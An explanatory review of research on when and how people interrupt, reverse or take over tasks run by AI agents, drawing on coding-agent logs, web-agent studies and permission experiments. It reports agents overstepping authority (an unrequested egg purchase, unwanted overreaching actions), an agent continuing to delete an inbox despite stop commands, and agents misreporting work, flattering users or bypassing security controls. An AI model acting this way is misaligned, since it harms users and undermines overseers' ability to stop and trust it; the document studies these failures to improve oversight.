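# When people want to step back into tasks run by AI agents: how it is studied and what has been found

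## What does it mean to step back into a task an agent is running?

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting instead of only answering. An agent asked about a weekend away might open the airline's website and book the flight, while a chatbot would only write suggestions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an agent as any AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do about it, and then acts towards a goal set by a user. The individual actions can be as small as fetching information from a website or clicking a button, which are examples from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

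Each such action is a step, and a run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the final result. Researchers often record a run as an ordered list of steps. A person may take some of those steps, so *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) marks each one as either the agent's or the human's. The runs in that study, on real websites, averaged between seven and nine steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes.

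### What a person hands over

A person who delegates a task to an agent hands over the work and, less obviously, many small decisions that the request left open. "Fix this piece of code", for example, does not specify how. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then interprets the request, plans, chooses its actions and decides how to report on them. At each of these stages, it can complete the task in a way the person did not intend.

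A more careful request may not be enough, because people do not always know their preferences beforehand. Some participants in Guo and colleagues' study realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. People also distinguish between doing work and making decisions. The participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Wang and colleagues recount a case in which an agent made a decision that the user had not delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

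### Four ways back in

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a weekend trip to see a friend, and the agent takes twelve steps to do it. In the first three, it opens an airline's site, enters the two cities and brings up the calendar. At step 4 it picks a Friday one week too early. In steps 5 to 10 it finds a flight, enters her details, finds a hotel room and fills in the payment form, all correctly, but for the wrong weekend. It pays for the flight and the room at step 11 and sends the itinerary to her and her friend at step 12.

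Re-entry is anything a person does to get involved again after handing over a task, whether the run is still going or has ended. It takes four forms, and the payment changes what each can achieve.

| Form of re-entry | After step 4, before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation request**: asking what the agent is doing, has done or will do, and why | She asks why it chose that Friday. The answer can still save the booking. | The answer helps her work out what happened and what to tell the airline. |
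| **Interruption**: pausing, stopping or redirecting the agent during the run | She pauses it at step 7 and gives it the right weekend. | Only step 12 is left to stop. The friend is spared a wrong date; the money has gone. |
| **Reversal**: undoing some or all of what the agent has done | The agent clears the date and repeats the steps that depended on it. | Someone has to cancel the flight and the room, if the terms allow it. |
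| **Direct contact**: working on the task herself, or dealing with a human being involved in it, without going through the agent | She picks the date by hand (a takeover) and lets the agent carry on (a handback). | She rings the hotel. |

Before step 11, the mistake exists only in a browser session. Afterwards, an airline and a hotel hold bookings in her name, and a button in the agent's interface may not cancel them. If she presses stop while the payment is going through, the agent could abort at once or finish the step first. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the things that determine whether an interruption control works at all.

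Real episodes tend to combine more than one form of stepping back in. One software user surveyed by Mittal and colleagues found that a coding agent had gone beyond its instructions. The user listed all the agent's changes, discarded them and redid the fix personally, which is a reversal followed by a takeover. Listing the changes is a borderline case, because the user learned from the files what the agent might have explained if asked. Cancelling a hotel room by telephone is also hard to classify, since it is a reversal carried out through direct contact. Anyone who counts these acts has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

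"Re-entry" is an umbrella word, not a standard term. Researchers mostly use the terms intervention, takeover, oversight or escalation, and they draw the boundaries differently. Guo and colleagues define an intervention event as an unbroken stretch of steps during which the human is in control, so only asking a question does not count. Feng and colleagues treat interruption and takeover as two mechanisms for transferring control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a principle of "interruptibility" that covers pausing, redirecting and stopping an agent as well as reversing its actions, which puts two of the four forms under one name. An "intervention rate" may therefore count different acts in different papers.

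Two studies give some reason to keep the forms apart. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 reported incidents and conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on the agent's setup, not only on the underlying model. An agent can have a good stop button but no way to undo anything. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had separate concerns about whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

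### Who starts it, and who needs it

Either the person or the agent can start a re-entry. The woman may look at the screen at step 7 and hit pause, or the agent may stop at step 10 and ask her to confirm. Agents stop at checkpoints, where the person can check their work, and at approval prompts, which ask permission for one step. Zhou and colleagues tested nine agent systems and found that those that could pause mostly did so because they were stuck, such as when they needed a login, and hardly ever to ask whether the work so far was right. The person therefore has to decide when to check. In their small preliminary study, six of eight participants said that being able to take control of the agent's screen still left them unsure when to do so.

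This difference matters when studying what people want. If the woman pauses the run unprompted, she shows that she wants to step in, but answering a prompt at step 10 shows only that she responds when asked. Without the prompt, she might still have spotted the wrong date, or she might never have thought to look.

Wanting to step in, needing to and actually doing so are three separate things, and in the trip example one can happen without another. She needs to step in from step 4 onward, but if the interface shows her only a progress bar, she has no particular wish to. She may feel uneasy at step 7 and still do nothing, because she cannot find the pause control or fears losing the seat. Or the agent may have picked the right date, and she stops it anyway because her friend has fallen ill. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats such mid-task additions, revisions and retractions as a normal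 part of working with web agents, so stepping back in is not by itself evidence that the agent made a mistake. Some people want to take part simply because they like the activity. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* valued planning or making things themselves, apart from whether they trusted the AI.

Stepping in does not always work, either. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

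The most worrying case is probably when a task needs someone to step in but the person has no wish to, and there is some evidence that this is common where the stakes are high. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced agent users rate written scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. The users generally expected the kinds they judged more serious to be less noticeable (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were estimating what they would notice rather than being tested on it. Still, the result suggests that the wish to step in is a poor guide to when the worst failures have happened. These include silent faults, which give no warning and leave the result looking finished.

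Whether she "needs" to step in also depends on the standard used. The standard could be that the outcome will be wrong, or that the agent does something she would not have authorised, even if it turns out well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes preliminary observations of the second case, in which users regretted an agent's action although its output was correct. If the agent had picked the right weekend but paid without asking, an outcome measure would record a success, and she might still be annoyed.

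### Where the question comes from

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, focusing on "supervisory control", in which a human oversees a partly autonomous machine. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, built a system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performed the well-defined subtasks under supervision. Much of the vocabulary comes from this work, but it involved trained operators and machines with fixed functions. As Wang and colleagues note, agents put ordinary users in charge of open-ended tasks described in everyday language. Nobody has divided these tasks into predictable and unpredictable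 parts in advance.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave the question a mathematical form in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for software in which person and program can each take the lead. Two of them are that users should be able to start and end an automated service easily, and that under uncertainty a program should do less but do it correctly, so that people have less to undo. His test case, LookOut, read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and, depending on the result, did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar.

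The choice follows from expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, *a* the benefit of acting over not acting when the user does want it, and *b* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting beats doing nothing when *p* exceeds the threshold

*p\** = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure the action is wanted. Asking the user usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it can be the best choice when the probability is in a middle range.

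LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close the calendar. In the trip, *b* is small at step 4 and large at step 11, but a wrong date at step 4 spoils every step after it. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues object that Horvitz's model covers single decisions and does not extend to long chains of dependent steps. The roles have also reversed, since the user now has to decide when to step into the agent's work, as LookOut did with the user's.

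### Intervenability

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) defines an intervention as a temporary change in how an automated process behaves, after which the process resumes. This excludes permanent changes of settings and emergency stops. People avoid emergency stops because they shut the system down and may force a costly restart. Herrmann gives the example of lorry drivers who dislike the false alarms of their automatic brake, so they switch it off and sometimes forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the brake only for a set time. A system has intervenability if its interface combines the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention requires.

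Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand, meaning above all how much planning. His examples come from self-parking cars, smart homes and warehouse ordering, but the levels carry over to the trip:

1. Pause the process or reject a decision, then let the system resume. She holds the booking until her friend confirms the weekend.
2. Take over in detail for a while, or alter a single decision. She sets the date and hands back.
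3. Change data, thresholds or rules for the present case. For this trip, she rules out any departure before the 20th.
4. Make such a change to see what happens. She raises the price limit to find out which flights appear.
5. Make a change that applies later. All bookings next month wait until she has read them.
6. Influence several linked processes and watch for side effects. She holds the flight, the hotel and a separate car hire together, because moving one affects the others.

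He then lists seven requirements for the interface. It must give people the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene, without making them remember the system's earlier state. It must make clear when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control meanwhile. The controls must be quick to reach. People must be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects, and the system must keep a record of interventions for later reflection. The interface should let people choose among those of the six levels that suit the application. Finally, it should let people act separately on what the system senses, what it decides and what it does. For example, an agent may have misunderstood "next Friday", or understood it and clicked the wrong date, and the two errors call for different corrections.

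The scheme works well for interruption and for takeover followed by handback, but less well for the other forms of re-entry. Explanation appears mainly as something a person needs in order to intervene, and reversal mainly as a property of a good interface. The scheme doesn't cover a woman who takes the booking away from the agent for good, because the agent never resumes. The effort an intervention takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since a level 1 pause at step 10 would save her the whole cost of the trip.

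Herrmann acknowledges that the levels have had little testing. He derived them from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and ran no study of his own. He knows of no complete intervention interface that anyone could evaluate. He says laboratory experiments are also difficult, because people intervene in response to exceptional problems that researchers cannot anticipate or systematically reproduce.

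## How can a study find out that someone wants to step in?

As Herrmann points out, researchers cannot stage exceptional problems at will. They also cannot observe a wish to step in directly, so they have to infer it from what a person does or says. The seven main methods are product logs, recordings of people at work on their own tasks, staged runs with planted faults, surveys built on written scenarios, interviews about past incidents, diaries, and comparisons between interfaces. Each would capture different evidence about the woman who booked the wrong weekend. A log might show only a pause at step 7, while an interviewer might hear about the phone call to the hotel.

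### Recording what people do

Participants in a log study use the product while the software stores their requests, the agent's steps and any interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects, whose developers had installed a tool that saves each session alongside the code. The researchers counted how often users stopped an agent in the middle of a turn, which is the work it does between a user's message and its reply. They also used a language model to find pushback, their term for later messages in which the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

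Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. A study that counted only interruptions would miss about nine objections in ten. However, a language model was used to classify messages as pushback, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

The dataset also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandons the agent's work entirely, because the tool saves a session only when the developer commits some code. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and should have been rated zero, the true average would be 58.6. The omission is a bigger problem for studying re-entry, because it excludes developers who take over by throwing everything away and writing the code by hand.

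*AgentLogs* (2026) makes the same criticism but gathers its data differently, from 635,886 sessions of agents that run on the software-hosting site GitHub, nearly all of them with GitHub's Copilot. Even with that many sessions, researchers can learn little about users who wanted to step in but didn't, because a user who watched uneasily and did nothing leaves the same record as one who was away from the screen.

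Researchers can get closer to finding out when someone wants to step in by recording people during tasks they chose themselves and asking about it afterwards. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people each did ten set web tasks and ten of their own. The researchers logged every step and then collected participants' reasons for stepping in. People presumably care more about the result of a task they chose, and their comments give reasons that a log doesn't record. But someone in a recorded session will probably watch the agent more closely than someone who is cooking dinner while it works. Self-chosen tasks also make it hard to compare participants. If one steps in twice as often as another, the cause may be temperament, or the agent may have made more mistakes on that person's tasks.

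### Why a click on "stop" is an imperfect sign

A user who wants to stop the agent will click to do so only if several conditions hold. The interface must have a control for it, and the user must be looking at the screen and notice the control. Using it must be less trouble than waiting, and the user must not have already resolved the issue at an approval prompt.

Suppose 100 people each run an agent, and 20 of them would want to stop it if they saw what it was doing. Ten of the 20 are not watching. Of the other ten, four answer no to an approval prompt, two let the agent finish and correct its work afterwards, and four stop it, so the log contains four stops. If the company removes the approval prompts, the number may rise to eight, because the four people who would have answered no may stop the agent instead. The number of people who want to stop it has not changed.

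Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that new Claude Code users have a low interruption rate because they tend to approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop one.

Whether people interrupt an agent also depends on what they risk by waiting. Half of the Claude Code turns that Baumann and colleagues recorded lasted about 20 seconds or less, and nine in ten took under a minute and a half. With turns that short, it may be easier to read the reply and then object than to press the stop key, which would help explain why pushback was so much more common than interruption. Waiting is riskier when an agent is ten minutes into a browser task that ends with a payment, so interruption rates from coding sessions are a poor guide to how often people would want to stop an agent that books travel.

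Some recorded interruptions are hardly spontaneous. Certain coding agents can write a plan and then signal that they are ready to carry it out. In Baumann and colleagues' data, that signal makes up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A user who steps in at that point is arguably responding to a checkpoint, so the interruption is weaker evidence that they wanted to step in unprompted than one in the middle of the work.

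Researchers also cannot easily use the outcome to check whether a stop was justified. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that a common reason for the low rating was that the user had interrupted before the agent produced anything useful. In those sessions the stop caused the low rating, so the rating is not evidence that the user was right to stop.

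A person who has looked away has no wish to step in, so even the most detailed log can't show one. A researcher can ask the woman what she would have wanted if she had seen the wrong date, but her answer would be about an imagined situation.

### Planting the fault

In a staged run, the researchers script the agent's actions in advance, including some faults. Every participant therefore faces the same faults, and the researchers know when someone should step in. This partly answers Herrmann's objection.

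In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through an imaginary day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan recorded which actions each participant let through, how many prompts they answered and how long they spent on these decisions.

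The researcher decides what counts as a fault here, and participants may disagree. One of the seven faults was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 30 allowed it. Some may have missed that the call was outside the task, and others may have been glad of it. Yan therefore separates two standards: whether the task authorised an action and whether the participant would want it. The rate at which people blocked overreach reflects only the first standard.

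The setting was also artificial. No real money or accounts were at stake, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were faulty, a rate few people would tolerate from an agent they used at home. Participants who see that many faults may start looking for them. Because participants only answered prompts, the experiment did not test whether they would have stepped in on their own. To test that, a staged run would have to continue without prompts unless the participant stopped it.

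### Comparing interfaces

Researchers can also give people the same tasks with different controls and see whether their behaviour changes. Yan's experiment also did this, with three permission systems. The first group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Under each rule, the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or must never do it.

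The first group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the second 54%, and the third, which had rules, 40%. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the first and third groups was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the second and third was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Yet participants' ratings of how much control they had were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably. A study that relied on these ratings would have missed the difference in behaviour. Comparisons of interfaces still often use such ratings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), for example, collected ratings and comments from 16 people on two permission systems. Because researchers could easily mistake irritation for trust, more studies could borrow a question from its screening questionnaire about how often people choose "Always Allow" just to make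 the prompts go away.

Comparisons like this give little evidence about which feature made the difference, because whole systems usually differ in several ways, as Yan acknowledges of these three systems. Yan also assigned people at random at first but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group, which weakens the comparison. More generally, a higher rate of stepping in under one interface doesn't show that people wanted to step in more. The interface may have revealed more of the agent's mistakes or just made people nervous.

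### Stated and observed wishes

Participants who wrote rules in Yan's experiment chose to have the agent ask them in 114 of their 140 rules. But when the agent asked about one of the seven actions that went beyond the task, they approved it 133 times out of 199, or 67%. Participants who had to approve everything allowed the same actions 40% of the time.

Selection could explain part of this difference. Participants who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. But selection cannot explain all of it, because 148 of the 245 overreaching actions in the rules group (60%) went ahead, even with those blocked by a "never" rule included in the total. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this.

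Someone may want to be asked about every purchase and still agree to each one. The approvals are worrying only if people would have refused on reflection, and we can't tell that from the blocking rate. Yan also asked participants about their preferences before the simulated day, which allows a better comparison. Even within that one short session, outcomes in the group that decided everything by hand matched those earlier preferences only about 75% of the time.

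Some evidence suggests that researchers should give more weight to choices than to statements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by describing what they wanted, and that many did not realise which method worked better for them. That experiment was not about interrupting agents, and choices can mislead too, since a bored participant may click "allow" mainly to get to the end. It seems best to collect choices and statements from the same person about the same action.

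### Asking people

In a scenario survey, participants read about an agent's behaviour and answer questions about it. Researchers can vary one detail at a time and ask about faults that would be too rare or too harmful to stage. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked each participant to make 20 permission decisions, and in five of them the agent requested data it did not need. Participants had to spot those requests themselves. Many scenarios instead describe what went wrong, so participants don't have to notice the fault, which is the hardest part of supervising an agent. Their answers show how people judge a fault once they know about it, but not whether they would have noticed it or bothered to act.

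Interviewers can ask about real events and reconstruct them in order. They can also learn about acts that no software recorded, such as ringing a hotel, and moments when someone wanted to step in but held back. The findings depend heavily on who takes part and what they remember. The survey that accompanied the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* had 115 respondents, but only 107 went on to the questions about permissions, after a screening question on whether they had ever noticed an agent asking for permission. Leaving out people with no experience to report is reasonable, but they may be the ones who supervise their agents least.

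Diaries shorten the time between an event and the account of it. Three recent diary studies of AI use, none of them about agents carrying out delegated tasks, show how much depends on what triggers an entry:

- For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people recorded short videos about three experiences with AI that they found noteworthy. For agent runs, this would favour dramatic failures.
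- Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) filled in a short form each time they used a model over four days. This captures routine use as well, provided that people remember to do it.
- In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people completed a morning check-in and an evening reflection for 14 days and logged moments in between. Five of the 24 participants withdrew.

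Prompts during the day are probably the design most likely to catch a wish to step in that someone never acts on. Eight minutes into a run, for example, a phone could show the question "Is there anything you would like to change?" But the question would also make people check on the agent, and some would then find a reason to step in that they would not otherwise have had.

### What people remember going wrong

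Interviews and surveys depend on memory, and Mittal and colleagues tested how reliable unaided memory is. They studied failures of delegation, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They compared complaints people posted online, incidents people remembered without help, and experiences people recognised after reading a scenario.

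The complaints came from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers drew up a first list of failures from 120 posts. A language model then searched larger samples for anything missing, which brought the list to 23 categories in seven groups. The researchers ran a model-based classifier on the whole collection, and it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On a test set of 95 posts labelled by hand by two researchers, 95% of the classifier's labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures, so the totals are probably too low.

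In the largest group, 29% of the failures, the agent kept running without progress, wasted resources or stopped too soon. In another 27%, it ignored instructions, departed from an agreed plan or planned badly. In 17% it misreported something, such as what it had done, and in 16% it misjudged its authority, usually by doing more than the user had allowed. The remaining failures were flattery, overconfidence and similar social failings (7%), information leaks (2.5%), and passing a check without doing what the user wanted (2%).

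The survey of 73 experienced agent users took place in July and August 2026. Participants first described a time when a delegated task had gone wrong. Each then read descriptions of five of the 23 categories, each with a short story based on the Reddit reports. For each category, they said whether it had happened to them, how serious and how easy to notice it was or would be, what they had done or would do about it, and how likely they would be to delegate again. This gave 365 ratings.

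Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure unaided, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, people reported having experienced all 23 between them. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery and apology beforehand, for example, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. How often people recalled a category unaided had no detectable correlation with how many recognised it from a scenario (Spearman's ρ = −0.060, where 0 means no relationship and 1 an identical ranking), and neither did the Reddit ranking (ρ = 0.031). Mittal and colleagues conclude that neither unaided memories nor Reddit posts give a reliable estimate of how common each failure is.

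That is probably right, but the two correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. The opening question asked for one occasion, so the comparison spreads a few dozen accounts over 23 categories. With 23 data points, a coefficient near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction. The scenario-aided figures are also imperfect. More people reported having experienced the categories that were considered easier to notice (ρ = 0.46). An agent may leak data without its user finding out, so the low number of people who reported a leak, one of 14, is weak evidence of how often leaks happen.

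The same problem affects the finding that more serious failures seem harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24 out of 5, and it was also among those they expected to be hard to notice. They rated wrong claims about which tools the agent had as the least serious, at 1.83. But some ratings describe real events and others imagined ones, in proportions that varied between categories. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than those who could imagine it happening to them. A category that few people had experienced would therefore tend to look both more serious and harder to notice for that reason alone. The category averages adjust for differences between participants but, as far as the paper describes them, not for whether the rated events were real or imagined.

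People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risk, which finds that people give more weight to dangers they have read about than to dangers they have lived through. But other explanations are possible. People can report only failures they noticed, which alone makes experienced failures look noticeable. The survey also recruited frequent users, so anyone whose agent had done enough damage to put them off delegating was unlikely to take part.

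When people described how they would change their work with agents, the most common remedy was clearer instructions (36%). After an agent overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict its permissions, and after a misleading report they tended to check its work by hand. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest new permissions, while those who had experienced one relied more on instructions and checking.

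The accounts of what people did at the time are more direct evidence about stepping back in. One participant stopped an agent that was building far more than necessary, left its changes out of the project and redirected the discussion, yet rated the failure "not at all serious". Severity ratings may therefore be a poor measure of whether someone wants to step in. Mittal and colleagues categorized only the long-term remedies, so the study does not show how often people interrupted the agent, reversed its work or took over.

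The paper also examined which failures researchers study, and found 214 research landmarks, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. Only 20 of these concerned agents acting on a user's behalf. Failures that more participants had experienced tended to have less developed research (ρ = −0.46). Running on without progress, which 11 of 17 raters had experienced, had no agreed name.

Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so one person shifts the share who had experienced it by six or seven percentage points. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering, and the Reddit communities also lean towards coding. Participants answered every survey question either from memory or about a hypothetical situation. The survey is a good catalogue of what can go wrong and how people think about it afterwards, but it had no question about whether people had wanted to step in while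 the agent was still running.

### Matching designs to questions

| Design | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Product logs | How often do users of this product stop or correct the agent, and at which steps? |
| Observed runs on people's own tasks | What was the agent doing when people stepped in, and what reasons do they give? |
| Staged runs with planted faults | Do people respond to a known fault, and how quickly? |
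| Scenario surveys | Which faults do people consider serious once they know about them, and what do they expect to do? |
| Interviews about recent incidents | How did a real episode unfold, including anything that happened outside the software? |
| Diaries or prompts during the day | When do people want to step in but do nothing? |
| Side-by-side comparison of interfaces | Do different controls change how often people step in? |

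## When and why do people interrupt a running agent?

The most extensive figures on interruption come from an analysis of Claude Code logs that Anthropic published in February 2026. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent mid-turn in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also made more use of full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

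Even when few turns are interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption grows with the length of the session. If every turn had the same independent chance *p* of an interruption, the chance of at least one in *n* turns would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten turns, that is about 40% at a rate of 5% and 61% at a rate of 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, reports about four turns for a typical session, for which the formula gives 19% and 31%.

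Turns are not independent, though. An agent that misunderstands a task tends to keep misunderstanding it, a hard task stays hard all session, and some people watch more closely than others. Interruptions therefore probably cluster in certain sessions, which leaves fewer sessions with any. Suppose all interruptions happen in a quarter of sessions, where users stop 36% of turns. The average is still 9% of turns, but the chance that a ten-turn session contains an interruption drops from 61% to about 25%. A good correction could have the opposite effect by making the next interruption less likely, but the estimates of 40% and 61% are probably still too high.

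### Why do experienced users interrupt more?

Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users tend to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have developed a better sense of when to intervene.

If this is right, some of the rise in interruptions only replaces refusals at approval prompts. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared, the agent by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts, which the company takes as a sign that reviewing them can become a habit. At a 3% refusal rate, about 6% of turns with two prompts would contain a refusal, more than the four-point gap between 5% and 9%. The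 97% covers all users rather than new ones, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that experienced users could interrupt more and still stop the agent less often overall.

Longer turns could also explain the rise. In Anthropic's later report, the agent took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts. An interruption rate of 5% over five actions is about 1% per action. At that rate, users would interrupt almost 12% of 12-action turns. Experts in that report are people who know the subject of the task well, not necessarily people who have used the tool a lot, so the numbers don't apply directly to experienced users. But if turns lengthen similarly with practice, experienced users may be no more likely to step in at any given moment, and perhaps less likely.

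The tasks probably differ as well. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder work. On its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, people seemed to be less involved in complex tasks, with some human involvement in 67% of the agent's actions, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. In both findings, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the task.

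The experienced users are also a self-selected group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Many people never use a coding agent that much, and those who found it frustrating have presumably left. There is a hint of this in the later report, where novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who close the program in annoyance may never press stop, so counts of interruptions could miss them.

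Finally, the defaults steered new users towards approving each step. Auto mode, in which Claude Code skips most of this manual review, is now the default on several plans, and this change could serve as a natural experiment. If new users now interrupt as often as experienced users did in February, the old gap was mostly due to the settings. No such figures are available yet. The report on 400,000 sessions covers how often sessions succeed and who makes which decisions (users make about 70% of those about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it), but it gives no new interruption rate. Its expertise ratings couldn't show whether the settings caused the gap anyway, because they depend partly on whether the user tends to correct the agent.

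Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced users can both be true, because the first is measured per session and the second per turn. The technology news site The Decoder summed up the February study by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is a fair description of a rise of four percentage points, but less fair given that the rate nearly doubled. The data show that people who stop approving each step still step in sometimes, but it is unclear whether they watch more attentively.

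### What are the reasons?

Anthropic also sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table ranks the most common reasons for each group separately, so entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
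| It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The largest group of interruptions, at 32%, includes both users who left something out of the request, such as which database to use, and users who caught the agent making a mistake, such as editing the wrong file. It would help to know how many interruptions were of each kind. The last three reasons, 19% in all, need not involve any mistake by the agent. The listed reasons add up to only 68%, so almost a third of interruptions had some other cause.

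Claude proposed a reason for each interruption based on the whole session and grouped similar reasons, and the researchers then merged and renamed some groups. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions themselves. A transcript shows what a user typed after pressing stop, but if the user typed nothing, Claude has to guess the reason. It would probably miss cases where the user stopped because they felt uneasy or their manager had just walked in. Because Claude was judging its own sessions, it may also too often classify its errors as missing context. Outsiders can't check this on Anthropic's data, but they could run the same sorting on public coding sessions and have people review a sample.

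Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells the product. It concludes from the study that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The interruption rates are compatible with that view, but they don't measure how much harm either style of supervision prevents.

The agent stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. The agent mostly stopped when it could tell that it needed something, such as a password or a decision between two designs. People often interrupted to provide something the agent had not asked for, so more questions from the agent would not necessarily replace interruptions. Anthropic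 also cautions that the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments.

### Watching 20 people use a web agent

Guo and colleagues could ask their 20 participants directly why they interrupted the agent. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 web runs, half on set tasks and half on tasks the participants chose. The participants were 20 to 30 years old and used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each action the agent proposes. They could let the agent proceed, pause it, or do the step themselves. The set tasks came from a public collection and included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The participants' own tasks could be anything that took more than one step, and 58% of them consisted of looking up information.

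The researchers calculated four measures for each participant. A ten-step booking has two interventions if the agent takes steps 1 to 4, the woman from the trip example corrects the date in steps 5 and 6, the agent takes steps 7 to 9, and she pays at step 10.

| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
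| Position | Average place of the human steps, as a fraction of the run's length | (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.7 |
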